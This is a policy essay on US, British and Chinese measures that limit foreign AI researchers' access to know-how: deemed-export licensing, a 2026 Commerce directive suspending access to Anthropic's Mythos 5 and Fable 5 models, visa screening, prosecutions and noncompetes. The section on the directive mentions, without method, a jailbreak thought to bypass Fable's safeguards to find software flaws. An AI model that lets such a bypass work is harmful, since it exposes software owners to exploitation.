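Governments can offer jobs and a safe way home to researchers who already have the know-how. They can also try to keep foreign researchers from acquiring it by controlling what they see at work. The United States has done this for decades through its deemed-export rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California can count as exporting it to that person's country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rule.

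BIS argues in its *Deemed Export FAQs* that "there is no more effective way of disclosing sensitive technical information" than working side by side in a laboratory or on a factory floor. This reasoning would have made sense to the physicists who struggled to copy the TEA laser.

### From technology to licence

In the regulations, "technology" means information needed to develop, make, use or repair a product. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and the technology for a listed item may need a licence, depending on the destination country. The rule also covers source code, the form of a program that people write and read, but not object code, the form that computers run.

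Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a company releases technology when a foreign person inspects something that reveals it, or when someone describes it to them in speech or writing. Being able to open a file is not itself a release. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" does not count because it reveals nothing.

A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (green card holder) or a protected refugee or asylee. If a person has ties to several foreign countries, BIS normally goes by the most recent citizenship or permanent residency. It gives the example of an Indian citizen with permanent residency in Britain, whom it treats as British. A Chinese engineer who became a permanent resident of Canada before taking a job in Seattle would count as Canadian. The State Department's separate, stricter rules on military technology count every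 country where the person has ever held citizenship, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, so the same engineer would count as Chinese too.

The employer then checks whether it would need a licence to send the same technology to that country. If so, and no exception applies, it must get a licence before giving the employee access to the technology. Upadhyay (2026), in *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*, notes that a company petitioning for an H-1B visa must certify either that the job needs no export licence or that it will get one first.

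### Applying for one named employee

Under BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024), each application covers one person, and BIS sends back any that name more. The employer supplies the person's passport, visa and work permit, a CV, and a letter explaining what the person will see, where, and what they will do with it. The CV must cover education, jobs, publications and military service, and account for any gaps. BIS's policy is to approve the application if it finds no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach the wrong users, and if the employer accepts its conditions.

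Under the standard conditions, the employee promises in writing to get any authorization the regulations require before passing the technology on. The employer reports every year on the employee's visa and job. If the employee has left, the employer gives the reason and the new workplace, if it knows them. These reports would give a state worried about a breakout a useful record of who had seen what, but they end once the employer has reported the departure, which is when inspectors would most want to follow the person.

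The employer must also submit a technology control plan, its written rules on who may see controlled technology. BIS looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training, and a programme for checking that the plan works. At a frontier AI company, the plan would have to cover models as well as files. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, writing in Just Security in July 2026, point out that an internal model can produce controlled information on request. They want companies to log employees' prompts and the models' responses.

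BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The average was 60 days in 2024 and 38 in 2023. BIS does not say how many of the applications were for deemed exports. It notes that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work, while a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) attributes delays to the Commerce Department's loss of about a fifth of its staff.

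The true wait may be longer, because the average excludes applications still pending. Companies told the US-China Business Council (2026) of applications pending for one to two years. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, exporters also reported much longer waits than the official average, though many of them dealt in semiconductors, which may get more scrutiny than a typical export.

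If 2,000 foreign researchers at frontier AI companies each needed a licence, BIS's caseload would rise by about 7 per cent, which would not overwhelm the system. The delay would be a bigger problem, because employers have to keep each researcher away from the controlled work until BIS grants the licence.

### What the rule does not cover

The rule does not apply to published information, such as journal articles, talks at open conferences and public web pages. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* also excludes the results of fundamental research, meaning research that scientists intend to publish and are free to publish. The regulations can apply to a result once a company decides to keep it secret. BIS could therefore control algorithmic secrets, but it would first have to describe them on its list. That would be difficult for methods that change every few months, and a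 precise public description might reveal some of the secrets.

The rule does not cover US citizens or permanent residents, whatever their plans. A researcher who gets a green card can immediately see controlled technology without a deemed-export license, and can still move to Beijing a year later. Many of the China-educated researchers at American companies are probably permanent residents or citizens already.

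General skill is harder to regulate. BIS's *§ 734.2 Important EAR terms and principles* (2014) included in its definition of a release the use abroad of "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States". BIS dropped this from its 2016 definition because it thought the clauses on inspection and on spoken or written exchanges were sufficient. A returnee who explains a controlled process to new colleagues may therefore still be exporting it, but one who can sense when a training run is going wrong can use that skill every day without disclosing anything on BIS's list.

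Another part of the regulations does restrict the use of skill. Americans need a licence to do certain work on missiles or on chemical or biological weapons in various countries, even if they disclose no controlled technology. If the United States promised to forgo frontier AI, a similar rule would suit its purpose better than the deemed-export rule, because it could stop Americans from taking frontier jobs abroad.

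The government has also chosen not to use the deemed-export rule in a field close to AI. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of advanced chips, the machines that make them, and the related technology. It exempted deemed exports, so the new restrictions did not require companies to get a licence before showing the technology to Chinese employees in the United States. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2023) warned that the exemption could let the technology reach China's military.

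BIS kept the exemption because officials thought the benefit of foreign talent to national security outweighed the risk that some employees would pass secrets to China, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024). They relied partly on companies to control access but had no programme to check whether the companies' controls worked. Government auditors had criticised similar gaps in the oversight of licensed employees in 2002 and again in 2011, when BIS still had no programme to monitor compliance with the security conditions on deemed-export licences. BIS later said it had fixed that problem.

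Officials made the decision on chips to keep American companies ahead, which they assumed required the best engineers from every country. A promise to forgo frontier AI would change that goal. A state that had stopped frontier work would lose much less by restricting access to what remained of it.

### Model weights and the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which contained the first American export controls on AI models. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the rule would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS would normally have approved exports to 18 friendly countries and territories, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and refused them elsewhere. Published weights were exempt, as were the weights of any closed model trained with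 less computation than the most advanced published model.

The rule also exempted deemed exports to "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or one of the friendly places, so an American company could apparently have let a Chinese employee work with its weights without a licence. Even this ambitious rule would have done little to limit what researchers at American companies learn, because it covered weights and not training methods.

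In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Brian Egan's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, in Just Security, describes the government's approach to exports of AI models over the next year as "hands off."

### Eighteen days in June 2026

Before the government acted against Anthropic, officials had discussed barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models. Khawam and Schnabel cite a report by The Information that industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in early June. Around the same time, a presidential memorandum told security agencies to help willing companies protect their best models, including by helping to vet staff.

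On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable, which the company had released that week, was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model anywhere in the world.

The government was worried about a jailbreak that might let users bypass Fable's safeguards to find and exploit flaws in software. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen evidence only of a narrow technique that found minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. Because the company could not tell which users were foreign, it disabled both models for everyone.

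Albergotti (2026) wrote in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that if the government applied the same policy to every laboratory, building frontier models might become illegal, because so many of the people who build them are foreign. A rule about nationality could therefore have halted frontier AI development without any promise to forgo it.

Legion LegalTech, an American start-up with developers in Canada, used Fable in its products. On 23 June, it sued the government in Washington, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

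A second letter, on 26 June, exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, a group of trusted partners and the partners' foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but did not mention Fable 5 (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Four days later, after a review, the department lifted the controls on both models (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Khawam and Schnabel warn that lifting the controls settled the matter only for those two models, and that the government could impose similar controls on any company's next model.

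Anthropic's foreign employees therefore had no access to Mythos 5 for two weeks. That is too short to tell how many would have left if the order had stayed in force, or how much slower the company's research would have been.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce relied on two legal powers. One lets it place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets it privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for an export, if there is an unacceptable risk that the export will help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce often sends such letters to chip companies, but Egan calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

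Mayer Brown raises similar objections, as does *Is Access to Fable an Export?* in the Harvard Law Review. Someone who uses a model over the internet sends it a question and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power. The clause on military intelligence names particular countries, whereas the letter applied to both Canadians and Russians.

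The government can reasonably reply that access can transfer some of what a model can do, because a rival can ask it a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The essay in the Harvard Law Review counters that the rule does not treat showing object code to a foreigner as an export, even though programmers can sometimes, with great effort, work out the source code from it. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone make a controlled item, but the letter applied to the models and not to particular answers.

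Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the government's best case. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, and officials who think a model is dangerous are prudent to stop access first and argue about the details later. That may justify a pause of a few days, but it does not explain why an engineer from Toronto whom Anthropic already trusted with its systems was a greater risk than an American customer it had never met.

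Legion asked the court to cancel the order. It argued that no entry on BIS's list covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It also argued that the order restricted informational materials, which Congress has protected from some kinds of sanctions. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, so the courts may never rule on either argument.

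The objections are weakest for the employees who matter most to a promise to forgo frontier AI. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that giving someone a model's weights is probably a release of technology. Showing a foreign engineer unpublished training code fits the definition of a release even more clearly. A government would therefore have a sound legal basis for licensing this kind of access if it first listed the technology.

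### Exclusion, vetting or no test of nationality

A licence can limit only what someone learns from now on. Suppose China has promised to forgo frontier AI, the United States has not, and American companies' secrets are nine months ahead of published work. A licence cuts off a Chinese researcher at one of these companies from its new methods today. If she goes home tomorrow, she takes the full nine months' lead with her. If she leaves in six months, she takes about three months' worth, and after nine months she has little to take except her skill. If the whole world stopped frontier work, a licence would have no new methods to restrict.

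Excluding foreign staff altogether would be the strictest policy and, in theory, would do the most to stop them learning new methods. But it works only if they stay where they are while their knowledge becomes outdated, and exclusion gives them a reason to leave, as losing his security clearance did for Qian Xuesen. At the rate Sheehan and Zhuang found among conference authors, about 17 of every 1,000 would leave for China in an ordinary year. If exclusion caused another 20 to go, departures would more than double. Exclusion would also drive out Britons and Canadians, while naturalized citizens and green card holders would keep their access.

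Khawam and Schnabel propose graduated vetting instead. Most employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names searched on government watch lists. People who use unreleased models, or who test whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, would answer questions about their travel, business ties and official contacts in countries of concern. The few who could copy weights or switch off safeguards would go through vetting similar to that for a government security clearance, with continuing checks afterwards. Some Chinese citizens would still need licences. They would also have to stay out of some weapons-related model tests, because the State Department's policy is to refuse them access to military technology.

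Companies would lose far fewer good researchers this way. One practical obstacle is a California law that gives job applicants the right to see certain background reports, and investigators do not want to show these to a possible spy. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation.

Their tiers would need changing to protect a promise to forgo frontier AI, because they are based on the harm someone could do by stealing weights or getting weapons information from a model. For a breakout, the most useful person may be a researcher who has never touched the weights but knows which ideas failed in the largest training runs. Vetting is also designed to find people who might break the rules, such as spies. It can't identify the more typical returnee, who is honest, passes every check, and three years later accepts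 a better job in their home country.

The least restrictive policy is to have no nationality test, which is roughly what BIS chose for chip technology. This policy takes advantage of the fact that most China-educated researchers stay in the United States if they can do good work there. While they stay, their home country can't use what they know in a breakout. But the Inspector General found that nobody checked how well companies guarded their secrets, and without checks companies may not guard them well enough.

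A company can limit access by job instead of nationality. If only the 50 people who need the results of the largest training runs can see them, a departing engineer takes less away, whether American or foreign. Such limits slow research because colleagues can't learn from each other's failures, so a company racing its rivals has reason to keep them loose. A government trying to protect another state's promise would probably have to require the limits and inspect companies for compliance.

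## Visa screening and prosecutions: measured effects on researchers

Employers can limit what foreign researchers see only after they arrive. Governments can refuse them visas beforehand, or later prosecute people who take secrets or hide foreign ties. Since 2018 the United States has often done both, mainly to Chinese citizens and Americans of Chinese descent, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

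### American visas

A foreigner is ineligible for a US visa if a consular officer has reasonable grounds to believe they are coming to break export laws. When an applicant's field is sensitive, the officer can ask Washington for a security review, known as Visas Mantis. An early published list of sensitive fields included artificial intelligence. The reviews took 67 days on average in 2003 and about 15 by late 2004, after the government simplified them. They are meant to catch people who already intend to take technology home, so they miss those who decide to return years later, just as vetting by employers does.

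Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020, bars some Chinese citizens from entering for graduate study or research because of their affiliations, regardless of their intentions. It applies to those who have studied at, worked for or taken money from an institution that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of putting civilian technology to military use. The government has not published a list of these institutions. It revoked more than 1,000 visas in the first few months and refused nearly 2,000 under the proclamation in the 2021 fiscal year. The proclamation covers only student and exchange visas, so an AI company could still seek a work visa for someone barred from coming for a doctorate.

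The rules became less predictable in 2025. In May the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students with Communist Party connections or in critical fields, but in August Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. In September Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country. Officials later said that graduates already in the United States could usually switch from a student visa without paying the fee. From early 2026 a new lottery for H-1B visas favoured better-paid applicants. Frontier AI companies can afford the fee and high salaries, so the fee and the new lottery probably hurt universities and start-ups more.

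China has meanwhile made entry easier for foreign scientists and engineers. Kim's *Coming Home* describes the K visa, a work permit introduced in October 2025 that doesn't require a sponsor. Chinese citizens don't need a visa to go home, but the K visa could help researchers who gave up Chinese citizenship to become US citizens.

### Britain's certificates

Britain screens people by subject and nationality before they apply for a visa. Under its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which began in 2007, most foreigners need a certificate to do postgraduate work in subjects with possible military uses. Citizens of the European Union, the United States, Japan and several other friendly countries are exempt. Applicants describe their planned work, past research and funding. The certificate covers one course or project, so a student who changes topic may need another.

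The scheme originally aimed to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Britain added advanced conventional weapons technology in 2020 and extended the scheme from students to researchers in 2021. Refusals of Chinese applicants rose from 13 in 2016 to 128 in 2020 and 1,104 in 2022. Much of this increase may reflect the wider rules rather than riskier applicants. The figures also don't record where the applicants refused in 2022 went instead, which matters if the aim is to keep them from helping a Chinese weapons or AI programme.

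### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage, including at universities. By December 2021, it had produced 77 cases against 148 people, according to an MIT Technology Review database. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, though many of the others were in China, where US authorities could not arrest them. Only 19 cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main federal law against stealing trade secrets. Nearly a third of the 77 cases concerned "research integrity", which usually meant that a scientist was accused of not telling a university or funding agency about ties to China.

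Prosecutors under the Initiative did win convictions for theft. An engineer at the oil company Phillips 66 admitted stealing secret battery technology, and a jury convicted a chemist who had taken formulas for drink-can coatings. The most serious case was against Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who was sentenced to 20 years in prison for trying to steal jet-engine technology. He had invited a GE Aviation engineer to China to give a talk.

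The cases against academics went much worse for prosecutors. *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans* reports that they charged about two dozen. Police arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021, and his research group broke up. Prosecutors dropped all charges a year later. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee. A jury convicted Feng Tao of the University of Kansas, but the courts threw out every count. The Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent, was convicted of lying about his payments from China and of tax offences, but not of passing on secrets.

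In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022), editor of the Science journals, wrote that there was hardly any evidence of trade secrets reaching China prematurely. This fairly describes the university cases, but not the company ones. The Justice Department formally ended the Initiative in February 2022 and adopted a broader strategy against several hostile states.

### How many scientists left

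The best-known measure of the Initiative's effect is a 75 per cent rise in departures of China-born scientists. It comes from research by the Princeton sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues, which some of the 2026 news reports of an exodus also drew on. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarizes the version they published in a journal in 2023. They searched a database of scientific papers for people with Chinese surnames who had first published from an American institution and later gave an address abroad. "China-born" is a loose description, since a surname does not reveal where someone was born. They counted 900 departures in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021.

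The Stanford summary does not state which years the 75 per cent increase compares. If they are 2018 and 2021, about 1,500 scientists left in 2018, and departures had been growing by 6 to 7 per cent a year since 2010. At that rate, about 1,800 would have left in 2021. The actual number was still about 45 per cent higher.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, counted only moves back to China and shows a less dramatic change. By 2018, the number of junior scientists returning each year was already four to five times its 2005–2010 level. By 2021 it was five to six times that level, except in the life sciences. Most of the growth among junior scientists therefore came before the Initiative could have had much effect. Returns of experienced scientists had grown three- to fourfold by 2018 and then sped up more than those of junior scientists.

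The pandemic also began after 2018, attacks on Asian Americans increased, Trump issued the 2020 proclamation, and Chinese universities kept offering more money. The number of Chinese scientists in America who could leave had probably grown too. A before-and-after count cannot separate these causes.

Of the researchers who left in 2021, about 1,760 (67 per cent) went to mainland China or Hong Kong and about 860 went elsewhere. More than 1,000 of those who left were life scientists.

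The count of scientists who changed address does not show what they took with them. It treats a biologist whose work is all published the same as an engineer who knows which large training runs failed, and it would often miss the engineer altogether. It also misses anyone who stays in America and sends files to China. Even a perfect count of departures would not show whether any project in China went faster as a result.

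Two other studies used comparison groups. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examined a related campaign by the National Institutes of Health, which began investigating undisclosed foreign ties in 2018. The study compared more than 113,000 American scientists according to whether they had worked with colleagues in China or in other countries. The output of those who had worked with colleagues in China fell relative to that of the others, especially when weighted by citations. This is better evidence that political pressure harmed research, but it does not measure how many secrets the investigations protected.

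The other, a 2024 working paper by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues, looked at graduate students. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese students became 16 per cent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did attend became 4 per cent less likely to stay after graduating. Both prospective students and graduates became more likely to go to other English-speaking countries. American pressure may therefore have affected whether students came more than whether they stayed, and some of the students it deterred went to allied countries instead of China.

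### Fear and grant applications

Xie and colleagues also surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more.

These percentages are probably too high for Chinese-American scientists as a whole. The sample was not random, and Xie and colleagues warn that its likely biases would exaggerate the Initiative's harm. They ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group founded in response to Chen's arrest. Thinking about leaving is also much weaker evidence of emigration than accepting a job abroad. Xie and colleagues write that only a very small share of Chinese-American scientists have returned to China, and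 89 per cent of their respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

Respondents chose anti-Asian hate and violence as a reason for feeling unsafe almost as often as government investigations (65 per cent against 67 per cent). Many people also return home for private reasons. Kim cites a separate survey of Chinese graduate students in America in which 41 per cent of those planning to go home gave family as their main reason.

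The answers about grants suggest that security may suffer as well as science. Of the 445 respondents who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84 per cent feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. The government learns about many scientists' foreign ties from those forms, so if frightened scientists give up federal money, it may know less about them than before.

### The national laboratories

The US Department of Energy oversees 17 national laboratories, which work on many subjects, including nuclear weapons, batteries and supercomputers. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission to use the laboratories for AI research. On 13 January 2026 eleven Republican senators asked the energy secretary to bar Chinese citizens from all 17, according to Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026).

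In a letter reproduced in Senator James Lankford's *Lankford, Cotton, and Colleagues Urge Department of Energy to Ban Chinese Nationals*, the senators wrote that about 3,200 Chinese citizens, not counting green card holders, were approved for access in the 2024 fiscal year. They argued that vetting could not solve the problem because there were too many people to check, China concealed these people's ties to the Communist Party, and it could force even honest scientists to hand over what they had learned.

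A second letter, from Senator Mike Lee (2026) and Cotton in June, reported about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 employees for the following year. The visits and assignments add up to 3,200, so access may have stayed level, with employees left out of the earlier number. Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) cites a much higher figure of 28,028 Chinese visitors in three years, but it also calls these "trips", so the total may count some people several times.

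According to MeriTalk, Congress had already barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from non-public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories from April 2025, unless the energy secretary grants a waiver. The Senate's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* would extend the ban to all 17 national laboratories and add Cuba. After consulting counterintelligence officials, the secretary could still admit a person whose work was worth the risk, but would have to tell Congress within 30 days. In June 2026 the bill's sponsors said Democrats were blocking it in committee. A House version followed in August.

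The fullest public debate took place at a February 2025 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Research Security Risks Posed by Foreign Nationals from Countries of Risk* (2025). Paul Dabbar, who had managed the laboratories during Trump's first term, said that Chinese employees had stolen inventions and taken them to China to commercialize. He also said his team had found many people at the laboratories working for China, some of them on nuclear weapons. He wanted a ban with waivers, so that officials would have to justify letting each person in.

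Senators could not test most of this in public. The committee's senior Democrat, Martin Heinrich, complained that they usually discussed the subject in classified sessions and could not respond properly in an open one. The strongest evidence for a ban may therefore be classified, as may any evidence that the thefts were rare or that existing checks had caught them.

Geraldine Richmond, who held Dabbar's post under President Biden, stressed what Chinese scientists contribute. She said 88 per cent of Chinese citizens who graduate in the United States are still there after five years and 81 per cent after ten. Without naming Qian Xuesen, one senator recalled how he had lost his clearance and then built China's missiles. The senator asked whether officials could tell a disloyal scientist from one who would leave only for lack of opportunity. Richmond described background checks but gave no evidence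 that officials could make this distinction.

The third witness, Anna Puglisi, a former counterintelligence officer, wanted stricter rules but opposed "closing our doors". She said that thieves often want the expensive parts of research that never reach a journal, including data, practical know-how and records of what failed. Statistics based on papers do not show how much of this unpublished material changes hands. In *The U.S. Department of Energy's Failures in Research Security* (2025), for example, the House Select Committee on China counted about 4,350 papers in two years that involved both Energy Department support and Chinese institutions, but anyone can read those papers.

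### What Chinese law requires

Several senators and witnesses relied on Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires organizations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Lee and Cotton say it binds every Chinese citizen wherever they live. The article does not mention citizens abroad, but Chinese officials can put pressure on relatives in China whether or not the law applies. A scientist whose parents live there may find it hard to refuse to help, even if they don't want to spy.

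The legal duty creates a real risk, but it is a poor basis for deciding whom to exclude, because it applies equally to people who are spying, people who have refused to cooperate, and people whom nobody has asked. The Senate bill is also inconsistent with the argument, because it exempts green card holders, who are still Chinese citizens with the same duty.

### Refusing students and losing researchers

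Richmond's figures can be used to test roughly whether turning students away denies China expertise. Suppose China has promised to forgo frontier AI and the United States, which has not, refuses visas to 1,000 Chinese doctoral students. If it had admitted them, about 190 would have left within ten years. Even if all 190 had gone to China, the other 810 would have been working in America. If all 1,000 instead train and work in China, the refusals reduce China's capacity for a breakout only if one American-trained returnee would add more to that capacity than about five people trained in China. If half of the 1,000 settle in countries such as Canada or Britain, the threshold falls to between two and three people.

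An ordinary doctorate abroad probably does not make much difference, since DeepSeek built its models largely with people who had never worked or studied abroad. A job on a frontier company's training team might, because it gives access to unpublished results. If the aim is to deny know-how, strictly screening people for such jobs makes more sense than turning students away.

Prosecutions and lab bans affect people who have already been trained. They can stop a thief and deter others, and statistics will miss some of the thefts they deter. But they also frighten people whose skills China wants, or put them out of a job. In 2019 Song-Chun Zhu, who ran an AI research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced that he would return to China. An article that spread on Chinese social media thanked Trump and the China Initiative for sending such scientists back, according to Xie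 and colleagues. Zhu, who may have had other reasons for leaving, now heads an AI institute at Peking University. Lieber also moved to China, taking a full-time post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen in 2025, two years after a judge sentenced him to six months of house arrest.

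## Noncompetes and trade-secret law: evidence from job changes

Employment contracts and civil trade-secret law limit researchers who change jobs, most of whom never face criminal prosecution. Companies use both mainly against rivals in the same country, but they can also try to use them when the new job is abroad.

### What each tool restrains

A noncompete bars an employee from joining a rival for a set time after leaving, usually one or two years. It applies whether or not the employee knows any secrets. A confidentiality agreement lets the person start the new job at once but forbids them to use or reveal the old employer's secrets. Trade-secret law punishes people who improperly take, reveal or use a secret, whether or not a contract mentions it. Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015), in *Regional disadvantage?*, explain that employers also want noncompetes because a company can easily see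 that a former engineer has joined a competitor but may never learn what she told her new colleagues.

None of these tools takes away a researcher's general skill. The English Court of Appeal distinguished trade secrets from skill in 1986, in a case about a sales manager who left a chicken company and set up a rival. A former employee must keep a real trade secret even if he has memorized it. Other confidential information becomes part of his own skill and experience, and he may use it after he leaves. American courts make a similar distinction. In AI, a company's rule for filtering training data might count as a secret, but a researcher's ability to tell when a training run is going wrong would not. A noncompete can keep the researcher from taking that ability to a rival for a year, but he still has it when the year ends.

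### The law where the laboratories are

California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, has refused to enforce employee noncompetes since the 1870s, but companies there have often used them anyway. Marx and colleagues cite a study of large public companies between 1992 and 2004, which found that 58 per cent of the Californian ones used noncompetes. They may do so because some people obey a clause without checking whether it is valid.

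The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban nearly all noncompetes nationwide in 2024, estimating that they bound about one in five American workers. Commissioners Ferguson and Holyoak, who had opposed the ban, repeat that estimate in their statement on abandoning the rule. Federal judges blocked the rule weeks before it was due to take effect, and in September 2025 the commission voted 3–1 to drop its appeals, according to Morgan Lewis' *FTC Rule Abandoned* (2025). Each state therefore still decides whether to ban noncompetes.

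British courts enforce a noncompete if it protects a legitimate business interest and lasts no longer than necessary. Employers can also put people on "garden leave", paying them but keeping them away from work. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that London-based Google DeepMind was holding some British staff to noncompetes of six months, or a year for some senior researchers, and paying them while they waited. Google said it used such clauses selectively. Britain has considered limiting noncompetes to three months (Smith School of Business, *Should Non Compete Agreements Be Non Starters*).

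Long noncompete periods have not stopped people from leaving DeepMind. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports an analysis by the data company Zeki, which tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. In early 2023 DeepMind was hiring about 12 people for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring only two for each departure. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. The figures cover DeepMind's staff worldwide, including those in California, where noncompetes are unenforceable, so they do not show how well British noncompetes work.

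Chinese law allows noncompetes of up to two years for senior managers, senior technical staff and others who know secrets, but the employer must pay monthly compensation. If the contract gives no amount, courts generally award 30 per cent of the person's former pay. AI companies use these clauses. In 2024, Chinese media reported that Alibaba had begun arbitration against Zhou Chang, a former technical leader of its Qwen models, after he joined ByteDance.

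### Enforcing a clause across a border

Even within the United States, a noncompete signed in one state may be unenforceable in another. Marx and colleagues describe a 1998 case in which an employee of a Maryland company took a job in California, and a California court refused to apply the noncompete because it conflicted with California policy. Since 2024, a California statute has declared such clauses void regardless of where the employee signed them.

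As a result, noncompetes do little to restrict movement between Silicon Valley and China. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Beijing has no valid noncompete. A researcher who moves from China to California, as Yao Xingchen did when he left Tencent for Thinking Machines Lab, may have signed one there, but a California court would not enforce it.

A move from London to China is less clear-cut. An English judge could order the researcher to honour the clause, and could punish them for ignoring the order if they returned or had property in Britain. But courts generally enforce foreign awards of money much more readily than foreign orders not to work. The employer's best leverage may be financial, since it can stop the leave payments and perhaps cancel unvested shares, though a rich new employer can make up the loss.

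Courts have more power over a job change when the new employer does business in their country. In 2005 Kai-Fu Lee, a specialist in speech recognition, left Microsoft to run Google's new operation in China, despite a one-year noncompete. A judge in Washington State let him recruit staff for Google but temporarily barred him from working on search and speech technology. Google, as an American company, had to take the order seriously, whereas a Chinese start-up with no American business would have had much less to fear from it.

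A state that promised to forgo frontier AI would face a further problem, because the employer decides whether to enforce a noncompete. A company that had stopped frontier research would have little commercial reason to pay former staff to stay idle, and an English court might find that the company no longer had a legitimate interest to protect. The state would probably have to impose the waiting period by law and pay for it.

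### Michigan's accidental experiment

States that enforce noncompetes differ from those that don't in many other ways, so comparing them is a poor way to measure the effect of the clauses. Michigan offers better evidence. It had banned noncompetes since 1905, but its legislature repealed the ban in 1985, apparently by accident, while overhauling antitrust law. Clauses that employees had already signed became enforceable, and local lawyers soon told their clients.

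Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) used the end of Michigan's ban on noncompetes in 1985 to study how these agreements affect job moves. A patent usually names the inventor and the employer, so an inventor's patents give a rough career history. They compared Michigan inventors with those in states that kept their bans, before and after the change, and allowed for changes in the car industry. Mobility in Michigan fell by about 8 per cent relative to the other states. The drop was largest among specialists, according to FindLaw's *Non-Compete Agreements Take a Toll on Specialized Technical Workers, MIT Researcher Finds*. People who train frontier models are also specialists, and few employers outside the industry need exactly what they know.

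Some Michigan workers apparently avoided noncompete clauses by changing fields. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) found that after the repeal, technical professionals there became more likely to switch industry than similar workers elsewhere, and that those who switched earned less, presumably because their old skills were less useful in the new job. A state trying to keep frontier skills out of use would want this outcome, though economists would count it as waste.

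Some inventors avoided noncompetes by leaving the state. Marx, Singh and Fleming followed 540,780 inventors between 1975 and 2005 and compared their risk of leaving a state before and after Michigan repealed its ban on enforcing noncompetes. The risk rose to 1.35 times its earlier level in Michigan and fell to 0.68 times in states that still refused to enforce the clauses, so Michigan's risk roughly doubled relative to those states. The extra emigrants went to states where noncompetes were unenforceable, and inventors with more influential patents and more collaborators were the most likely to go.

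The apparent doubling depends heavily on the comparison states, because more than half of it, on a logarithmic scale, comes from a fall in departures there. These states included California, where the growing computer industry gave inventors good reasons to stay. If departures from Michigan would not have fallen in the same way without the repeal, its effect was closer to a 35 per cent rise in departures. However, the result did not depend on any one industry and did not appear in placebo tests.

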